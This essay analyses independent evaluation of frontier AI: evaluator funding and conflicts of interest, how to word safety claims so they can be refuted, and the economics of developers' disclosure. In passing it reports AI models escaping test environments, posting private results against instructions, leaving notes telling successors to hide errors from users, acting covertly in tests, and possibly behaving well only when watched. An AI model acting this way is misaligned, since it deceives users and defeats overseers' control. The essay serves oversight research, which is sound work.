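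Accuracy pay would be the riskiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges' reading could be treated as the truth. But when two AI evaluators disagree, the first may have found something the second missed, and a bonus for agreement would then penalize the better evaluator. It would be safer to test evaluators on cases where somebody knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires an inspector changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI fund could do this by having engineers train a model to hide a particular kind of flaw, then checking which evaluators find it.

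### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer can get a lenient verdict from honest evaluators by consulting several in private and publishing only the most favourable result. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluator's assessment, and evaluators make their mistakes independently. If the developer consults four of them, the chance that at least one passes the system is 59%.

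Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, have a similar problem because the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. One would expect this if the agency favoured its customers, although it doesn't show that any particular borrower shopped around for a better rating.

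Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the CDOs more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could do better, so hiring experts is not enough if the commercial side of the firm decides what it publishes.

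In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay for ratings upfront. An AI evaluator could ask for the same term. An evaluator that has already been paid in full can't lose its fee over an unfavourable finding, although it can still lose the next contract.

A lenient rating is worth more when regulators accept it automatically. In 2024, American insurance regulators based the official risk designations of more than 152,000 securities on private ratings. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that the regulators' own staff were among those who warned against "blindly" relying on the ratings. A working group hopes to adopt, before the end of 2026, a framework for checking the rating agencies.

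AI regulators could make the same mistake. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that under Illinois's SB 315, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will commission their own audits and publish summaries. If officials check only that an audit exists, developers will have reason to look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this. One useful term would require developers to name every evaluator they had approached, including those whose reports they didn't use.

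### Who pays for AI evaluation in 2026

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

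Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, an idea it had already proposed in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt the models it is supposed to assess, and a damning report could cost it far more than the evaluation contract is worth.

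Accenture does have some interest in the evaluation being valid. If it recommends Claude to its clients and Claude then harms them, they will blame Accenture too. But many of the people at risk from a dangerous model are not Accenture's clients.

The arrangement is not exclusive, and Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Having several customers would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them. It wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict, because Accenture announced a business partnership with OpenAI only days before a similar one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

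On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies or accept any reward that depends on their findings. The letter leaves room for argument about what counts as "significant", but a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff would probably qualify.

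These conditions still allow a developer to choose an evaluator and pay it a flat fee. The fee doesn't depend on the findings, but the developer's decision to hire the evaluator again might.

METR relies on donors instead. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported that by mid-October six METR employees had office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic.

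Donors can also create conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it doesn't take money from AI companies' executives.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticizes the Forum's members more broadly, noting that many share donors and employ former AI industry staff. His examples include Guidelight, whose chief executive was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

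The Forum has an independence standard, AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is assessing, worries about being invited back, and writes a favourable report.

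Shared donors and former colleagues don't show that any particular finding was wrong, and METR has publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports. But several of the gaps Bak-Coleman describes look easy to close. An evaluator could disclose its donors' investments and forbid its staff to discuss jobs with a company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. Bak-Coleman is right that future access is a harder problem, as METR found in its 2026 pilot.

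### Should developers choose?

Developers have three serious arguments for choosing their own evaluators: security, competence and speed.

An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models and methods that would be very valuable to a rival. Reuters reports that some of the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property is also relevant to assessing risk, so a developer can't always protect its secrets by keeping them out of the evaluation. The developer reasonably wants to know who will see them, which justifies a right to object to particular people, such as someone who recently worked for a competitor, but not a right to pick the evaluator.

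Competence matters too, because a poor evaluator can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Anthropic points to Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI. That would be useful for evaluating a system like Heron, which does ordinary office work, but less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The developer doesn't have to judge competence itself. In Gujarat, the regulator certified the auditors, and the researchers then drew from those certified.

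The companies' strongest argument for paying evaluators directly is speed. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, and notes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it can't work inside every developer at once. If developers waited for a better funding system, they would keep training and releasing models in the meantime with fewer outsiders watching.

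Critics reply that an evaluator's willingness to publish bad news depends on what happens to it afterward. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act. He fears that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff".

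Arrangements justified by urgency may last after that argument has weakened. The first evaluators will develop the methods and train the staff, so they will be the obvious candidates when a law requires audits. An interim arrangement should therefore have an end date.

### Four ways to choose and pay

The main designs differ in who holds the money and who picks the evaluator.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Cost | Dependence on access |
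|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | Weak, because the evaluator wants to be rehired | Can hire quickly, but the developer decides which skills matter | Developer pays; easy to start | High; the developer can end both the fee and the access |
| Donor pays | No fee from the developer, but donors may have stakes in the industry | Strong in a few small groups | Free to developers and taxpayers; donations can dry up | High; the developer can refuse the next evaluation |
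| Pooled levy | Strong if the fund chooses and developers can't withhold payment | Depends on how many qualified evaluators exist | Developers share it, along with the cost of running the fund | High, unless paying members must also grant access |
| Public body assigns | Strong against developers, but open to political pressure | Can use outside experts if it can attract them | Taxpayers, or a fee on developers | Low if the law compels access |

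Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit that would select and pay the assessors. This resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat system. Payments would have to be compulsory and follow a fixed formula, such as a share of revenue, because otherwise a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing.

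There seems to be enough money for such a fund. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year. If five developers each paid in that much, the fund would receive $1 billion a year, many times what METR has raised. Qualified people are harder to find, and a sudden increase in funding could simply attract consultants who learn the job as they go. The fund would probably have to spend much of its early budget on training.

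A public body can have the legal power both to choose an evaluator and to require access, as the European Commission does under the AI Act. But a government might choose evaluators for political reasons, picking lenient ones if it wants its national companies to win or harsh ones if it has fallen out with a company. Assigning several evaluators and publishing the reasons for each choice would make either abuse easier to spot.

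American lawmakers have mostly preferred to license evaluators and let developers hire them. The FRONTIER Act would do this, and in September California enacted a framework for private verifiers and a register of AI auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer can still look for the most lenient licence holder. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors" with the authority to revoke accreditation. If that body also repeated a random sample of evaluators' tests, its role would be similar to that of the engineering colleges in Gujarat.

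A levy, with an independent fund or public body assigning evaluators from an accredited list, looks like the best of these designs. Until one exists, an evaluator paid by the developer can ask for some of the same protection in its contract: the whole fee in advance, a term of several years that the developer can't cut short because of a finding, and permission for a second team to repeat some of the tests. The evaluator should also disclose its other business with the developer. These terms would be a very small burden on a developer with a sound safety claim.

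## Wording the claim so that evidence could refute it

Even an independent, well-paid evaluator cannot test a claim that no result would contradict. Developers often make such claims. In November 2026, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic explained that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A customer might take the phrase to mean that the new model is less likely to hurt anyone. If the new model then did more damage than the old one, the statement would still be true in Anthropic's sense, because the scores would still be better.

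A claim is refutable if the parties can describe, before anyone looks at the evidence, a result that would make the developer withdraw the claim. To describe such a result, they have to settle seven things.

### What the wording has to fix

1. The decision. What will the developer do if the evaluator accepts the claim, and what will it hold back from if the evaluator rejects it? Evidence that justifies a trial with fifty engineers may be much too weak for a public release.
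2. The system. The claim may cover the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. One of its examples is whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.
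3. The setting and the users. The definition of a safety case that Feakins and colleagues quote from the older industries requires a system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".
4. The harm and its severity. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), advise developers to break the promise that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's server. An investigator can look for a copy of the weights elsewhere, while people could argue for years over whether an event was a catastrophe.
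5. The acceptable level of risk. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could argue that catastrophe through scheming is "unlikely". That is reasonable in a sketch, but "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a million. Anthropic wrote in its own sketches that a safety case should ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe.
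6. How long the claim holds. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they judged the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Without that date, a reader could take their findings as a verdict on a system they never saw.
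7. What would reopen it. A claim can go stale before its expiry date, for instance if the developer gives the model access to the internet.

Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. Giving the claim an expiry date and a list of conditions for reopening it meets much of this objection. The wording stays fixed long enough to test, and the parties know when they must rewrite it.

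### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a careful developer can leave open. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then argued from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. The claim was clever because DeepMind could make it without proving anything about the model's goals, which is much harder to do.

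*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, written by six reviewers, describes the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and commends DeepMind for publishing its tests. DeepMind deserves that credit, since it could have avoided all the criticisms that follow by publishing nothing.

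The reviewers first had trouble establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The top claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if misaligned. Most of the text concerns only severe harm through scheming, and the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. A single disaster would refute "could not", but DeepMind could still defend "almost certainly" after one. Barrett and colleagues took DeepMind to mean the broader claim, about severe harm of any kind, because it expected human oversight to prevent such harm whether or not the model was scheming. In that case much of the argument depends on oversight, and DeepMind did not say who would oversee what.

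The system and the setting were also unclear. DeepMind did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also did not specify whether "model" included memory, tools and the software that lets a model work through long tasks. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with eleven components, including monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind had tested only one of these components, the language model itself.

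DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper it described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a threshold to assess the case, so they set their own: a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based it on a British government risk scale and on New York's RAISE Act, which by their account starts at 50 people killed or severely injured. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be severe under the New York law but not under the reviewers' definition.

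The missing threshold affects the reviewers' best objection. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers answered with the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, so it exceeds the reviewers' threshold for severe harm and contradicts the premise. Knight Capital lost about $460 million, which is below that threshold. If severe harm means significant harm to humanity, DeepMind could reasonably reply that neither accident qualifies. Both sides could agree on the facts of both accidents and still disagree about whether they refute DeepMind's premise.

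The reviewers rated the test results as moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but as weak support for the broad claim that the model lacks such stealth in actual use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. These ratings are judgements, and the reviewers decided against publishing numerical scores because the inputs would have been too subjective. But the reasons for the lower rating of the broad claim are fairly convincing. A model that cannot work out where it is running during a test might, in actual use, find that information in its instructions or in a retrieved document. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was performing to the best of its ability on the tests.

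DeepMind set a loose time limit by extending the case to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this too informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. Customers want models that are better at planning and at understanding other people's beliefs, so developers work hard to improve these skills, which also help a model deceive. Four months might be too long if the next model improves sharply, or needlessly short if it barely changes. The reviewers want developers to list the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider deployment or news of a new kind of threat.

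The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. The public summary document for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework, published later, calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards they thought appropriate for a deployment decision. If DeepMind intended the case as research, many of the gaps can simply be addressed in the next version. But if it relied on the case to deploy the model inside Google, those gaps weaken its justification for doing so. The reviewers attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

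### Four claims about OpenAI's models

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says outside evaluators should start from the developer's claims and try to verify or falsify them. It is about to try this at OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months. They will look for "subversion", which Apollo defines as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors.

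OpenAI's announcement lists four claims for Apollo to assess, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them on his blog, thezvi. The table pairs each claim with an example of a finding that would refute it.

| Claim | What would refute it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Training did not incentivize subversion" | Records showing that a model earned more reward when it evaded a monitor | Which training runs; whether an accidental incentive counts |
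| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" | A test in which the model tries to switch off its monitoring | How strong the tests must be; whether any rate above zero is acceptable |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" | A log of one attempt | Which models and dates; whether testing counts as use |
| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" | A known example that investigators fail to find | Who must detect it, how quickly and how often |

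These claims are much better than "our models are aligned". Apollo has defined the behaviour it is looking for, and if the first three claims are read literally, one clear example would refute any of them. Absolute claims like these are hard to prove, though, so a report that Apollo found no subversion would not establish how thoroughly it was able to search.

Apollo has also tied the claims to a decision, writing in October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that developers must be able to make all four claims confidently if they are to continue developing frontier AI safely. But the claims do not commit OpenAI to pausing anything if one turns out to be false.

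The choice of models and dates could decide the third claim by itself. The attack on Hugging Face in July began with an escape from an isolated test environment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another incident, in which an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. If the claim covers July, counts tests as internal use and treats the isolated environment as a control mechanism, it is already false, but these incidents are irrelevant if it covers only the months from November. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the same choices would determine how many of them count. Apollo's access is limited to agreed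 models and periods, so the parties have presumably settled some of this, but a reader of the eventual report will need to know what they chose.

The second claim needs a rate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that two models OpenAI and Apollo had trained not to act covertly still did so in 0.3% to 0.4% of tests. That was a large improvement, though part of it may have come from the models noticing that they were being tested. On a literal reading, even one covert act involving subversion would refute the claim. If OpenAI considers some rate low enough, it should state that rate and the tests used to measure it.

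The first claim depends on what counts as an incentive. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This looks like subversion, since Apollo's definition includes undermining the control of a successor. But the notes alone don't refute the claim, because a model can develop a behaviour that its training never rewarded. To check whether training rewarded the notes, somebody would have to compare the rewards the model received with and without them. Apollo Research has proposed examining such records, including reward signals, intermediate versions of the model and the developer's responses to warning signs.

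The wording of two claims also changed between Apollo's post in October and OpenAI's announcement in November. In October, the second claim was that strong tests suggest the model has no "propensity for subversion". In November, it was that strong tests do not elicit subversion. The November version covers only the model's behavior in tests, not its propensity, so it could be true of a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. The fourth claim changed from subversive reasoning that "would be detected" to reasoning that "would be detectable". A plan to disable a monitor, written in a log that nobody reads, would fit the second wording but not the first.

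Apollo's November announcement also uses "elicit" and "detectable", so OpenAI did not simply weaken the claims. The narrower versions may be all that a team of six can assess in four months. But Apollo considered the broader versions necessary for safe development, so confirming only the narrower ones would leave part of the case for safe development unproven.

The fourth claim deserves the most attention because the others partly depend on it. If investigators could not recognise subversive reasoning, then finding none during internal use would mean little. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its results similarly relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. That ability may weaken as models change, so the fourth claim needs an expiry date more than the others do. The third claim is about the past and can remain true for ever, but it will become less useful for deciding what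 to do with newer models.

### Better evidence or a narrower claim

When the evidence is too weak for the claim, the developer can improve the evidence or claim less. DeepMind could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the memory and tools it would have in actual use. Or DeepMind could have claimed only that the model did poorly on the company's own stealth tasks, a claim the reviewers thought the results supported fairly well.

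Claiming less is usually quicker and often makes a statement more accurate. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, introduces more sources of variation in the result. If a developer insists on a broad claim, that claim may therefore be very uncertain.

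A narrow claim may no longer support the decision. Narrowing is honest when the developer says what it has left out and either narrows the decision to match or covers the rest another way. Sam Bowman of Anthropic gives an example in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Anthropic limited its report to sabotage, so readers know not to treat it as evidence about other problems, such as models that flatter their users or the misuse of models to make weapons. Anthropic left these out because they call for different tests and safeguards. It also called the document a "risk report" because it thought "safety case" would suggest a rigour that AI safety has not yet reached.

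If a developer narrows its claim but keeps its original plan, the claim no longer supports the decision to go ahead. Suppose DeepMind had claimed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on certain tasks, and had then given it to all of Google's engineers. That decision would have depended almost entirely on an unstated inference from those tasks to the engineers' work. This would be hard to object to afterwards because DeepMind would have said nothing false.

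A release can also be dangerous even when each of several narrow claims about it is sound. DeepMind's framework, for example, assesses misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research separately. Barrett and colleagues point out that this misses combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model.

An evaluator can check for both problems by listing everything the decision would allow and crossing off whatever the claim covers. For each remaining item, the developer should provide evidence, point to another safeguard or agree not to do it. The evaluator should do this before reviewing the evidence. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead they spent part of the review, which took about four person-months in total, working out what the claim was about.

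### Rewriting a claim in three rounds

Suppose the company that owns Heron starts with the claim "Heron is safe for our engineers to use."

In the first round, the evaluator asks what would show that Heron was unsafe. The company replies, "Our reviewers miss fewer than one in a thousand of the flaws that Heron deliberately puts in its code." This is a great improvement because a test could refute it. But it puts no limit on the total risk, which also depends on how many flaws Heron inserts. If reviewers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each flaw and Heron inserts a thousand, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

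In the second round, the evaluator asks for a limit on the total. The company can't promise a lower miss rate, so it offers to suspend Heron whenever reviewers catch a serious flaw, until an investigation has ruled out sabotage. If reviewers check one piece of code at a time and are equally likely to miss each flaw, Heron can get a flaw through before its first suspension only if they miss the first one, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. The company will lose some working days to honest mistakes. In return, the evaluator agrees to count only flaws that could expose customer data or take a service down for an hour. The company accepts that a flaw Heron notices and leaves in place counts as deliberate.

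In the third round, the evaluator points out that all 3,000 of the company's trials used website code. The company also wants Heron to write payment software, which a different team reviews. Testing that team would take months, so the company drops payment software from the claim and blocks Heron's access to it. The company wants the claim to last a year and the evaluator wants three months. They settle on six, with conditions for reopening it sooner:

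> From 1 January to 30 June, the current version of Heron, with its current tools, may write website code for our own engineers, and a human will review every piece before use. The chance that a serious flaw planted by Heron goes into use before we first suspend Heron is below one in a thousand. We will suspend Heron and reassess this claim if we retrain it, give it new tools or change the review process, or if we find that Heron planted a serious flaw or that any serious flaw got past review.

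The two sides still have to agree on how many planted flaws the reviewers may miss in a new test before the claim fails. A log could also show that the company broke its promises, for example if website code went into use without review or Heron opened a payment file. If the company wants Heron to write payment software in March, it will have to make a separate claim and test the other team's reviews.

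## How unequal information shapes what the developer shows

Once the parties have agreed on the wording, the developer has to support the claim and usually decides which results the evaluator sees. Heron's owner, for example, could present the test in which its reviewers caught every flaw and withhold the one in which they missed four. This selective disclosure can mislead an evaluator even if every figure the company shows is accurate.

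The evaluator can draw an adverse inference, treating a refusal to show evidence as a sign that the evidence is bad. Economists have worked out when this is reasonable, mostly by studying sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie, but may say nothing or say something vague, such as "at least six". A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by saying so. For the same reason, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers who think this way assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's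 statement, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

Economists call this result unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises Paul Milgrom's version, also from 1981. The firm with the best news discloses it, so a silent firm must not have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on.

Suppose developers' test results are spread evenly from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe), and each developer wants the evaluator's estimate of its system to be as high as possible. If no developer showed its result, the evaluator would estimate 0.5 for each system, so every developer with a result above 0.5 would show it. The results still hidden would then average 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 would show its result too. This continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain by showing its result.

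The same reasoning suggests that if a company claims its reviewers miss "fewer than one in a thousand" flaws, the evaluator should assume a rate close to one in a thousand, because a company with evidence for one in ten thousand would have said so.

Unravelling works only if everyone knows the evidence exists, showing it is free, and the evaluator can verify it. Grossman set aside claims such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which are too vague to check. If unravelling always worked, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

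AI developers don't behave as the theory predicts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although some of the fall may reflect new scoring criteria and newly added companies. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If unravelling worked, the company with the least overlap would have published its figure, putting pressure on the company with the next least to do the same.

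Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be very open. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions. Assuming the worst about what a developer withholds changes its behaviour only if somebody acts on that assumption. Ordinary users rarely will, but an evaluator can refuse to accept the developer's claim.

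A developer can also have an innocent reason to keep quiet if disclosure itself would do harm, a case Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In the example above, suppose that showing a result hurts the developer as much as losing 0.1 from its score. Developers with results below 0.2 will then keep quiet. For an AI developer, disclosure might reveal a trade secret or show criminals how to misuse the model. An evaluator can reduce this harm by offering to read the result in confidence. If the developer still refuses, its refusal is stronger evidence of a bad result.

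A developer may also be unsure what its audience wants to hear, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog article covers this case. For example, a high score on a biology test would please a drug company and alarm an evaluator who worries about biological weapons. Showing the result privately helps here too, because the developer has only one audience to consider.

### When the result may not exist

Unravelling also fails if the evaluator isn't sure the developer has a result to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pretend to have none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the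 same idea.

Suppose that a developer holds a result with probability *q*, and that results are still spread evenly from 0 to 1. The developer shows its result if it is above some cutoff *t* and otherwise claims to have none. The evaluator then hears nothing from two groups:

- Developers with no result. They make up a share 1 − *q* of all developers, and their systems average 0.5.
- Developers hiding a result below *t*. They make up a share *qt*, and their systems average *t*/2.

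The evaluator's best estimate for a silent developer is the average over both groups:

> ((1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2) / ((1 − *q*) + *qt*)

A developer whose result is exactly *t* gains nothing by showing it and nothing by hiding it, so this estimate must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives:

> *t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*

The cutoff is 1/3 when *q* is 0.75 and 1/6 when *q* is 0.96. The table shows how the meaning of silence changes as the evaluator becomes more confident that a result exists.

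| Chance that the developer holds a result | It hides results below | Share of all developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even a little doubt about whether a developer holds a result lets those with the worst results hide them. When 99% of developers hold a result, those with the worst 9% of results can still hide them, and the evaluator will estimate 0.09 for a system that may really be at 0.01. This hurts developers who truly have no result. When 75% of developers hold one (*q* = 0.75), the systems of those without a result average 0.5, but the evaluator estimates 0.33 because it can't tell these developers from the ones hiding a bad result.

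How suspicious an evaluator should be of a developer's silence therefore depends on the test. Smith thinks the disclosure model suits clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, better than earnings forecasts, because a firm almost always knows something about its own earnings. A frontier developer also almost certainly has results from cheap, routine tests of its AI system, so silence about those is a bad sign. But it may well have no result from a three-month trial with unannounced flaws, so silence about that is less suspicious.

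The evaluator can remove some of the doubt by asking precise questions. A developer can easily evade "Do you have any other relevant evidence?", but "Has anyone at the company measured how often reviewers miss Heron's flaws when they don't expect a test?" calls for a yes or a no, and a false "no" may expose the company to penalties. The timing of a disclosure can also reveal that the developer was withholding evidence. Jung and Kwon point out that investors sometimes learn bad news on their own, and management then releases information showing that things are less bad than feared. If Heron's owner responds to a damaging leak within a day by producing a six-month-old test, the evaluator knows that the company already had the test before the leak.

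Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. AI developers also disclose bad news. OpenAI, for example, reported that models it had trained not to act covertly still sometimes did so. An evaluator who has seen a developer volunteer bad results before has less reason to take its silence as a sign that it is hiding something.

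### A register of tests

The most direct remedy is a register of every test the developer runs, similar to a clinical trial register. Before each test, the developer would record the version of the system, what the test measures and how large it will be. Afterwards it would add the result, or the reason there isn't one. The evaluator needs to see the register, but it doesn't necessarily have to be public.

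A register makes silence informative because the evaluator no longer has to guess whether a result exists. If the register lists a test and the developer won't show the result, the evaluator can assume the worst, so unravelling works again. If the register lists no test, the evaluator can go back to estimating 0.5 instead of 0.33. Honest developers with no results therefore have a reason to support a register.

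The hard part is deciding what counts as a test. Engineers try things out on a model all the time, and filling in a form for each attempt would be impractical. But if the register covers only official tests, Heron's owner could run an unregistered trial with 200 planted flaws and register the full test only if the reviewers did well. It would be better for the testing software to register tests automatically, at least those that bear on the claim. The evaluator would still need a way to check that the register is complete, such as comparing it with records of computer use.

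### Choosing not to test

A register can list only tests that someone has run, and a duty to disclose results can make developers less willing to run them. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical.

In the example with results from 0 to 1, suppose the evaluator estimates 0.5 for a developer that hasn't tested. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can test in secret and show only a result above 0.5. Half the time it will have such a result, averaging 0.75, and the rest of the time it can keep quiet and receive 0.5. Its average is 0.625, so a cheap test is worth running. Evaluators will realise this and become suspicious of developers who claim not to have tested, which pushes those developers to test and disclose as well. If disclosure is mandatory,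 the developer has to show bad results too. Its average after testing is then 0.5, the same as without testing, so even a cheap test is a waste of money.

The incentive to avoid testing is stronger when a bad result would stop a release. If Heron's owner may use Heron without a test but must suspend it after a bad result, a test can only hurt the company. Requiring the company to enter the test in a register doesn't change this. Companies that already suspect a test will go badly have the most reason to avoid it.

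Some economists don't think less testing is a problem. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is better for sellers. Some information only helps its owner get a better price without making anything more valuable, so money spent getting it is wasted. But a safety test can lead a developer to fix a system or keep it off the market, which is worth a great deal to people who neither buy nor sell it.

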